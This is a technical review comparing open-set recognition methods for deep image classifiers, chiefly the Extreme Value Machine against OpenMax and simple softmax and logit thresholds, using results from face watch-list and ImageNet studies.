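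In *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, Li, Atoui and Li (2025) studied a simulated chemical plant in which examples of the same fault form separate clusters when the plant runs in different modes. They split each class into one cluster per mode and fitted a Weibull distribution to the largest distances from each cluster's centre. Average accuracy over 18 tasks was 98.0%, compared with 89.9% for the same network with one centre per class. The single-centre version was slightly more accurate on six tasks but fell to 57% on its worst, so the harm from using one centre presumably depends on where the unknown fault lies.

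A few stray points can also distort a model based on one centre. *Open-Set Recognition with Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (2020) argues that class members far from the centre badly skew the Weibull fit, and it too uses several subclusters per class. OpenMax excludes some of these points by averaging only correctly classified images. In the EVM, a stray point gets its own acceptance radius and doesn't change the fits of other points in its class, although it can shrink the margins of other classes nearby.

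### An unknown near an isolated class

In the earlier isolated-class example, a class's members lie within distance 1 of each other, and the other known classes are at least 20 away. The EVM gives an unknown class at distance 5 from the isolated class an inclusion probability of about 0.9999.

OpenMax fits its curve to distances of at most 1, so the outlier probability at distance 5 is practically 1. Even a distance multiplier of 2.3 would extend the fitted distances only to 2.3. Moving the other classes from 20 to 200 would not change this fit. This is the clearest advantage of modelling a class by its own spread.

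OpenMax judges distance by the spread of a class's own training data, so it can wrongly reject members of the class if those data understate the spread. Suppose a class has only 20 training images, all taken in similar conditions, and a new member photographed in different light lies at distance 3 from the class mean. OpenMax is likely to reject it, while the EVM accepts it because no other class is close.

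### An unknown among known points

Like the EVM, OpenMax fails to reject unknown images whose features overlap with those of known ones. It measures distance from the class mean, and such an image is no further away than ordinary members of the class. The class scores don't help either, because the network computes them from the same features.

van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, state this limit for every method that works on a finished network's outputs. Bendale and Boult likewise expect OpenMax to miss unknown classes that are close variants of known ones, such as another kind of shark. They keep the probability threshold partly for such inputs, since some of them produce weak scores.

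Cosine distance can create overlap that was not in the original features, because it ignores a vector's length. Van den Bergh and colleagues classify OpenMax as insensitive to length for this reason. But length still has some effect on OpenMax through the class scores, because shorter feature vectors usually produce smaller gaps between scores and so less confident probabilities.

### Only one known class

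With only one known class, the EVM has no points from other classes, so it cannot fit any curves. The developer could supply known unknowns as the other-class points. *Large-Scale Evaluation* suggests adding such data to make the EVM more stable even when there are many known classes. With only one known class, though, these examples would determine every margin, so a different collection could produce a very different classifier.

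With a single known class, OpenMax's distance model still works, because it needs only the class's own points and their mean. But softmax over one class always gives a probability of 1, so a network trained this way learns nothing, and the features have to come from a network trained on another task. The revision step also fails, because $\alpha$ can only be 1, which makes the factor $(\alpha-i)/\alpha$ zero and leaves the score unchanged. A developer would have to drop that step and reject inputs directly when their outlier probability is too high. Bendale and Boult describe this simpler rule but prefer the full method, because the right threshold depends on the unknown inputs.

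## Accuracy on deep features against OpenMax and simple thresholds

Invented cases show how each method can fail, but not how often it fails on real data. Two main tests compare the EVM with simple thresholds on deep features. The EVM clearly beat a threshold on similarity on photographs of faces, but it usually did worse than a plain threshold on the network's own scores on ImageNet images.

### Recognising faces on a watch-list

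Manuel Günther, Steve Cruz, Rudd and Boult ran the face study, *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, in 2017. The task resembles checking faces from an airport camera against a watch-list. Most people who pass the camera are not on the list, and the system should name those who are and ignore everyone else.

The study divided the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild by how many photographs each had:

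- The 602 people with more than three photographs were the known classes. (The slides for the talk say 610.) Three photographs of each went into the gallery of stored examples, and the rest were for testing.
- The 1,070 people with two or three photographs were known unknowns, like airport staff who pass the camera every day. One photograph of each was available in training.
- The 4,069 people with a single photograph appeared only in the test.

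Günther and colleagues used VGG, a network trained for face recognition, to extract 4,096 deep features from each photograph. They then compared three ways of scoring a new face against the gallery. The simplest was cosine similarity, either to the closest of a person's three photographs or to the average of the three. Using the closest photograph makes this method a nearest-neighbour classifier with a rejection threshold.

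The second method was linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which learns a projection that pulls members of a class together and pushes different classes apart. It treated all the known unknowns as one extra class and used cosine similarity in the projected space as the score. The third was the EVM with cosine distance and without dimensionality reduction. Each gallery photograph had 2,873 other-class points, including the known unknowns.

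On the 602 known people alone, the methods were almost equal. The best identified up to 96% of faces correctly, and the EVM had a slight advantage. The methods differed more once the test included people outside the gallery. The measure, which Koch and colleagues also used later, was the share of known faces that a method accepts and names correctly at a given false alarm rate.

With the known unknowns, LDA and the EVM did about equally well, while the cosine threshold lost much of its performance at low false alarm rates. With new people, LDA outperformed the EVM at higher false alarm rates, but its performance dropped sharply at low ones. The EVM's performance dropped less, and it beat the cosine threshold at almost every rate.

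Günther and colleagues plot these results as curves and give only one open-set figure in the text: at a false alarm rate of 1%, the EVM identified about 60% of the known faces. They calculate that a camera capturing 100 people a minute would then raise one false alarm every minute and miss 40% of the people on the watch-list. The curves mean little at much lower false alarm rates, because 0.1% of 4,069 people is only four.

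The comparison with the cosine threshold favors the EVM in two ways. The EVM learned from photographs of 1,070 extra people, which the cosine threshold did not use. The EVM also sets a separate scale for each gallery photograph, so a person with many lookalikes gets a smaller acceptance radius, while the cosine method applies one threshold to everybody. Older techniques such as Z-norm can also adjust for each person. Z-norm rescales a person's similarity scores by assuming that their similarities to other people follow a normal distribution. Günther and colleagues describe parts of the EVM as an improved Z-norm but left a comparison between the two for later. The study therefore gives good evidence for adjusting scores to each person, but much weaker evidence that the adjustment needs a Weibull curve.

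### What the distance multiplier does

In the face study, Günther and colleagues also replaced the factor of one half with an adjustable distance multiplier. They set it to 0.7 and used a tail size of 500, about 17% of the other-class points. They chose both values on the test data because the dataset was too small to split further. Tuning on test data would normally be a serious flaw, but they report that performance changed surprisingly little with either setting.

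For the multiplier, the formula explains why. Let $\lambda_i$ be the scale fitted to the full distances, and let $\alpha$ be the multiplier. Then

$$\ln\bigl(-\ln\Psi_i(x')\bigr)=\kappa_i\,\bigl(\ln d-\ln\lambda_i-\ln\alpha\bigr),$$

where $d$ is the distance from $x_i$ to the input. If every point had the same shape $\kappa$, changing $\alpha$ would add the same constant to every score on this scale. The order of the scores would stay the same, and so would any result measured at a fixed false alarm rate. In exact arithmetic, the multiplier affects such a test only to the extent that the shapes differ.

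Large multipliers also made the inclusion probabilities of many unknown faces round to exactly 1. No threshold could then separate these faces from the known ones, so low false alarm rates were impossible. Steep curves make this rounding likely. With a shape parameter of 81, as in the earlier example with margins around 10, double-precision arithmetic rounds $\Psi$ to 1 for every input whose distance is less than about 63% of the scale parameter.

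### The ImageNet comparison

Günther later co-wrote a paper on a larger test, which had a less favourable result for the EVM. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024), Halil Bisgin, Andres Palechor, Mike Suter and Günther used three sets of ImageNet classes, which they call protocols.

| Protocol | Known classes | Known unknowns | Classes seen only in the test |
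|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dog breeds | Other four-legged animals | Distant categories such as devices, vehicles and food |
| 2 | Some dog breeds | Other dog breeds | Other four-legged animals |
| 3 | A mixture of categories | Similar categories | Similar categories |

Protocol 1 should be hard for ordinary classification, because dog breeds look alike, but easy for rejection. Protocol 3 is the reverse, and protocol 2 lies between them.

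For each protocol, Bisgin and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image network, in three ways. Ordinary training used only the known classes. The second way added a "garbage" output for the known unknowns. The third was entropic open-set training, which adds no output but teaches the network to be undecided about known unknowns. With $K$ known classes, its loss for such an image is

$$-\frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}\ln p_c,$$

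which is smallest when every class has probability $1/K$. The network can achieve this by shrinking the image's deep features towards zero, since a feature vector of zeros gives every class the same score.

They then applied five scoring methods to each network. The two simplest were thresholds on the highest softmax probability and on the highest logit, the class score before softmax. The others were OpenMax, the EVM and PROSER, which fine-tunes the network on artificial unknowns made by mixing the internal features of images from two known classes.

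For the best possible performance, the EVM used cosine distance and kept every training point. Bisgin and colleagues tuned its tail size and distance multiplier on separate images of the known classes and the known unknowns. Unlike in the face study, the other-class points in the fits did not include the known unknowns.

### Correct classification at a fixed false-positive rate

The measure uses two quantities, both of which depend on the threshold $\theta$:

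- The false-positive rate is the share of unknown test images whose highest class score is at least $\theta$.
- The correct classification rate is the share of known test images for which the right class has the highest score and that score is at least $\theta$.

Suppose a test has 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown images. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the evaluator raises the threshold until only 10 unknown images pass. If 600 known images also pass and 550 of them have the right label, the correct classification rate is 0.55. At a false-positive rate of 100%, the method rejects nothing and this rate equals ordinary accuracy.

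This makes methods with very different score scales comparable. But the threshold is set using the unknown test images, so the measure shows how well a score separates known from unknown images, not whether a developer could find the right threshold in advance. Some methods have no result because so many unknown images get the maximum score that no threshold reaches the desired rate.

For tuning, Bisgin and colleagues added up the correct classification rates at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%, counting missing values as zero. The table shows the tail size and distance multiplier that gave each EVM the highest sum.

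| Training | Protocol 1 | Protocol 2 | Protocol 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 and 0.4 | 300 and 0.3 | 100 and 0.5 |
| Garbage class | 75 and 0.7 | 1,000 and 0.2 | 500 and 0.5 |
| Entropic | 1,000 and 0.2 | 150 and 0.2 | 1,000 and 0.2 |

The tail sizes follow no clear pattern, and Bisgin and colleagues conclude that every new dataset or application needs its own tuning. Six of the nine multipliers are below the original 0.5 and one is above it.

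### Results with ordinary training

The table below shows the correct classification rate when the network was trained only on known classes and the unknown test images came from new classes. A dash means no threshold reached the false-positive rate.

| Scoring method | Protocol 1, 1% | Protocol 1, 10% | Protocol 2, 1% | Protocol 2, 10% | Protocol 3, 1% | Protocol 3, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
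| Softmax threshold | 0.319 | 0.550 | 0.189 | 0.440 | – | 0.540 |
| Logit threshold | 0.503 | 0.656 | 0.280 | 0.501 | 0.211 | 0.519 |
| OpenMax | 0.554 | 0.616 | 0.173 | 0.416 | – | 0.546 |
| EVM | 0.307 | 0.589 | 0.189 | 0.452 | 0.182 | 0.524 |
| PROSER | – | 0.585 | 0.223 | 0.474 | 0.246 | 0.518 |

The EVM is not the best method in any column. It is far behind OpenMax on protocol 1 at 1%, ahead of it on protocol 2, and slightly behind it on protocol 3 at 10%. Its results against the softmax threshold are mixed, and the two are practically tied on protocol 2 at 1%.

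The logit threshold does better against the EVM, beating it in five of the six columns and trailing by half a percentage point in the other. It also needs no distance calculations, stored training points, or tuning of a tail size or multiplier.

Small gaps in this table are weak evidence that one method is better than another. All the rates for protocol 2 are multiples of 1/1,500, so the test apparently had 1,500 known images. The EVM's lead over OpenMax there at 10%, 0.452 against 0.416, would be 54 images. Bisgin and colleagues report one result for each combination, and training the same network a second time could change the rates by a similar amount. The gap of 25 percentage points on protocol 1 is much harder to attribute to chance.

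The EVM looks better when judged by its AUC for separating known from new images, which was 0.916, 0.820 and 0.815 on the three protocols, compared with 0.881, 0.773 and 0.801 for the softmax threshold. It also beat OpenMax on protocols 2 and 3. The logit threshold did best on all three, with 0.969, 0.852 and 0.836. Bisgin and colleagues strongly discourage using the AUC for this task because it ignores whether accepted images get the right label. The AUC also summarises performance across all false-positive rates, while most applications need a very low one.

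### The collapse after entropic training

Entropic training helped almost every method except the EVM. The next table shows results for protocol 1 at a false-positive rate of 1%. "Known unknowns" here means new images from the classes used for tuning.

| Scoring method | Ordinary training, known unknowns | Ordinary training, new classes | Entropic training, known unknowns | Entropic training, new classes |
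|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 0.191 | 0.319 | 0.605 | 0.408 |
| Logit threshold | 0.219 | 0.503 | 0.662 | 0.496 |
| OpenMax | 0.309 | 0.554 | 0.627 | 0.586 |
| EVM | 0.238 | 0.307 | 0.176 | 0.031 |

With new classes, the EVM's accuracy fell from 0.307 to 0.031, while OpenMax's rose to 0.586. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the EVM reached 0.604, not far below the softmax threshold's 0.667, so it lost accuracy mainly at strict thresholds. On protocols 2 and 3, no threshold brought the EVM's false-positive rate on new classes down to 1%.

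Bisgin and colleagues generally doubt that the distances between known classes can predict unknown ones. They also offer a more specific explanation for the EVM's weak results, which is that settings tuned on the known unknowns probably work poorly on new classes, especially on protocol 1, where the new classes differ most from the known unknowns.

This explanation fits the results with ordinary training fairly well. There the EVM beat both thresholds on the known unknowns but fell behind both on the new classes. However, OpenMax was tuned in a similar way and did not fall behind on the new classes.

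Poor transfer cannot explain the EVM's collapse after entropic training, because the EVM also did badly on new images from the classes used to tune it. Its rate there was 0.176, against 0.605 for the softmax threshold. On the tuning data for protocol 1, the EVM's best total over the four false-positive rates fell from 1.51 with ordinary training to 1.43 with entropic training, while OpenMax's rose from 1.58 to 2.29. None of the 80 combinations of settings let the EVM benefit from the better-trained network.

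Cosine distance is a more likely cause. Entropic training separates known unknowns from known classes largely by the length of their feature vectors, and cosine distance ignores length. For example, a network might have two classes and two features, with each feature serving as the score for one class. A known image with features (10, 0) then gets a softmax probability of 0.99995 for its class. If training shrinks a known unknown's features to (0.1, 0), its highest softmax probability is only 0.52, and almost any threshold rejects it. But the cosine distance between the two vectors is zero, so an EVM that has stored the known image gives the unknown one an inclusion probability of 1.

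Only a few shrunken vectors would, by chance, line up so exactly with a stored point. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold would have to rise above the scores of those few, and most known images would then fall below it. At 10%, those few can pass without affecting the threshold much. This would explain why the result is 0.604 at 10% but 0.031 at 1%. It would also explain why OpenMax avoided this problem, because OpenMax also measures cosine distance but applies it to class scores, which do depend on vector length. Running the EVM with Euclidean distance on the same networks would test this explanation, but Bisgin and colleagues used only cosine distance.

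Van den Bergh and colleagues, a group that includes all four of the 2024 comparison's authors, later found a weakness in entropic training. They retrained networks on the same three protocols and found that when known unknowns resemble a known class, training that shrinks the features of the unknowns also shrinks those of the known class. They call this magnitude collapse. To show it clearly, they trained networks on handwritten digits with the letters a to m as known unknowns. The digit 1 looks like an "i" or an "l". Depending on the scoring method, networks trained to shrink unknown features correctly accepted between 58% and 89% of the 1s, but over 96% of the digits other than 1 and 9.

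On the harder ImageNet protocols, entropic training often did worse than ordinary training. A garbage class did better, particularly with scoring methods that use feature length. In the 2024 comparison, by contrast, entropic training beat the garbage class in almost all cases. Known unknowns had less weight there in garbage-class training than in entropic training, which may explain some of the difference.

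The later study included OpenMax but not the EVM. Its findings are still relevant because a developer may have good reason to avoid the training method that hurt the EVM most. With a garbage class, the EVM had its best results in the comparison on protocol 2. At a false-positive rate of 10% on new classes, it scored 0.449, the highest of the five methods. At 0.1%, it scored 0.113, the highest for any combination of training and scoring on that protocol. On protocols 1 and 3, it scored lower than the softmax threshold.

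### Is the EVM "highly inferior" to a softmax threshold?

Bisgin and colleagues write that the EVM is "highly inferior" to the softmax threshold where known unknowns and new classes differ, especially on protocol 1, and that it brings no improvement on protocol 3. Their results only partly support this.

For new classes, each training method has six comparisons, one for each of three protocols at false-positive rates of 1% and 10%. The table shows how many times the EVM did better. If only one of the two methods reached the false-positive rate, that method counts as better.

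| Training | EVM ahead of softmax threshold | EVM ahead of logit threshold | EVM ahead of OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Garbage class | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Entropic | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

One of the four wins in the first row, on protocol 2 at 1%, is by a single image. Even so, "highly inferior" does not accurately describe the EVM on an ordinary network. On protocol 1 it was 1.3 percentage points behind the softmax threshold at 1% and 3.9 points ahead at 10%. On protocol 3 it reached a false-positive rate of 1%, which the softmax threshold could not.

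The phrase does fit the networks trained with known unknowns. On protocol 1 at 1%, the EVM was 16 points behind the softmax threshold on the network with a garbage class and 38 points behind on the network with entropic training.

The results against the logit threshold are more damaging to the EVM, which was ahead in only 3 of 18 cases despite having tuned settings and a full set of stored training points. A developer who already has a trained classifier would need a special reason to choose the EVM over the threshold, which requires one comparison per image.

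### Why the face result was better

Several differences between the two studies could explain why the EVM did well on faces and poorly on ImageNet, and the most important may be the methods it was compared with. The face network was trained on a separate collection of people, so it has no softmax probabilities or logits to threshold for the people in the gallery. The alternatives all compare feature vectors, and the EVM was the best of them at handling people outside the gallery. In the ImageNet study, the network had a trained output for every known class, which the competing methods used and the EVM did not.

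The face study also gave the EVM known unknowns as other-class points. Bisgin and colleagues did not try this on ImageNet, so its effect there is unknown.

A third difference is the data used for fitting. On ImageNet, Bisgin and colleagues fitted the EVM to the same images that had trained the network, which may be why it needed such small multipliers. They propose trying separate validation images. The face study, whose features came from a network trained on other data, used a multiplier of 0.7, while most of the ImageNet multipliers were between 0.2 and 0.5. This only weakly supports the explanation, because performance on faces barely depended on the multiplier.

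### The case for a good ordinary classifier

Boult's own laboratory, which developed both OpenMax and the EVM, has since criticized them. In the paper on COSTARR, Rabinowitz and colleagues, including Boult and Scheirer, call the two methods interesting but write that neither led to algorithms "much better than just using a good close-set classifier", meaning an ordinary classifier with no training for rejection. They test neither method in the paper and cite only one earlier study as evidence.

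In that study, *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on standard benchmarks of digits and small photographs, with some classes held out as unknown. They found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and the AUC for detecting unknown ones. On ImageNet, across many kinds of network, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both.

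Vaze and colleagues suggest that this is because the usual training loss rewards probabilities that match how often the network is right. A network that generalises better should therefore have more accurate probabilities, making low confidence a better sign that an image belongs to no known class.

They therefore improved the training of an ordinary classifier, with more varied images, longer training and other standard techniques, and then applied a logit threshold. This equalled or beat the best specialised methods and set records on four of six benchmarks. When they made the same improvements to the leading specialised method, its advantage almost disappeared.

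This is strong evidence that a simple threshold on a good network is hard to beat, but only indirect evidence about the EVM. The correlation on the standard benchmarks comes from softmax thresholds and two versions of ARPL, a method that learns, for each class, a point in feature space to represent everything outside that class. A correlation across networks also doesn't show that the scoring method is unimportant for any one network. On protocol 1 of the ImageNet comparison, the softmax threshold, OpenMax and the EVM all had an accuracy between 67% and 69% before rejection, but their scores with new classes and a false-positive rate of 1% ranged from 0.307 to 0.554.

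The comparison by Bisgin and colleagues supports the verdict on the EVM better than the study that Rabinowitz and colleagues cite does. The verdict on OpenMax is too sweeping, because OpenMax far outperformed the softmax threshold on protocol 1 and narrowly beat the logit threshold there at 1%, though it had no such advantage on protocols 2 and 3. When known and unknown classes were similar, none of the methods offered a worthwhile improvement over the softmax threshold.

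Rabinowitz and colleagues also argue that methods like OpenMax and the EVM lose accuracy on known classes because they ignore the network's class weights. The ImageNet results show little such loss. With ordinary training and no rejection, the EVM's accuracy was half a point below the network's on protocol 1, one point above it on protocol 2 and two points below it on protocol 3.

### Newer networks and nearest neighbours

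Very few benchmarks seem to have included the EVM since 2024, and no published comparison appears to test it against simple thresholds on features from recent large transformers. The 2021 work on self-supervised features, for instance, compared EVM-based systems with other incremental learners. Recent studies do show how the EVM's competitors perform on newer networks and whether distances between features still help reject unknown classes.

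Rabinowitz and colleagues tested scoring methods on networks trained to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table shows results for unknown images from NINCO, a collection designed to exclude those classes. The measure is the area under the curve of correct classification rate against false-positive rate, so a high score requires both correct labels and correct rejection. ConvNeXt V2 is a recent convolutional network and Hiera is a transformer.

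| Scoring method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt V2 | Hiera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 0.664 | 0.754 | 0.760 |
| Logit threshold | 0.625 | 0.735 | 0.706 |
| NNGuide | 0.419 | 0.639 | 0.620 |
| Similarity to class means | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.812 |

The fourth row is a simplified version of COSTARR. It stores the mean feature vector of each class, assigns an image to the class whose mean has the highest cosine similarity, and rejects the image if that similarity is too low. It beat the softmax threshold on all three networks, both here and with each of the three other collections of unknown images. The full method also uses the features as weighted by the network's last layer, and multiplies the similarity by a rescaled logit. These additions improved the results slightly.

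Deep features therefore contain information about unknown classes that a softmax threshold misses, and distance-based methods need not perform as poorly as the EVM did on ImageNet. Storing one mean vector per class was enough to extract much of that information here, with a tiny fraction of the EVM's storage, so future tests of the EVM should include class means as a baseline.

The softmax threshold also beat the logit threshold on all three networks. Since the logit threshold did better on the first two ImageNet protocols, neither is a safe choice as the only baseline.

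NNGuide adjusts a network's confidence according to an image's nearest neighbours in a stored set of training features, so it has the most in common with the EVM of these methods. It did badly on ImageNet but has done very well elsewhere. Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025) tested scoring methods on animal photographs in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*. They used fixed features from BioCLIP-2, a large pretrained model for images of living things, and trained one small classifier on African animals and another on Swedish ones. The table gives the AUC for detecting species outside the training data.

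| Scoring method | African animals | Swedish animals |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 0.931 | 0.912 |
| OpenMax | 0.925 | 0.916 |
| NNGuide | 0.929 | 0.978 |
| PostMax | 0.942 | 0.806 |

OpenMax was within a percentage point of the softmax threshold on both datasets, as the conclusion from Boult's laboratory would suggest. NNGuide had the highest AUC of all nine methods on the Swedish data but was slightly behind the softmax threshold on the African data. Huo and colleagues point out that the unknown species were harder to tell apart from the known African animals because both sets of photographs came from the same source. PostMax, a later method from Boult's laboratory that divides the highest logit by the length of the feature vector, came first on one dataset and third from last on the other.

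Plain nearest-neighbour distance also remains a common baseline outside image recognition. In *Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification with Feature Fusion and Vision Transformer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used transformers to recognise ten radio devices by the effects of tiny hardware flaws on their signals, and to detect five rogue devices. They compared their detector with OpenMax, nearest neighbours and other methods, but not with the EVM.

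The direct evidence on whether the EVM improves on nearest neighbours therefore comes from older features. It beat the nearest-neighbour threshold in the 2017 face study, where it also had extra training data. In the tests by Koch and colleagues, its variants had a clear advantage on CIFAR-100 but not on faces or handwriting.
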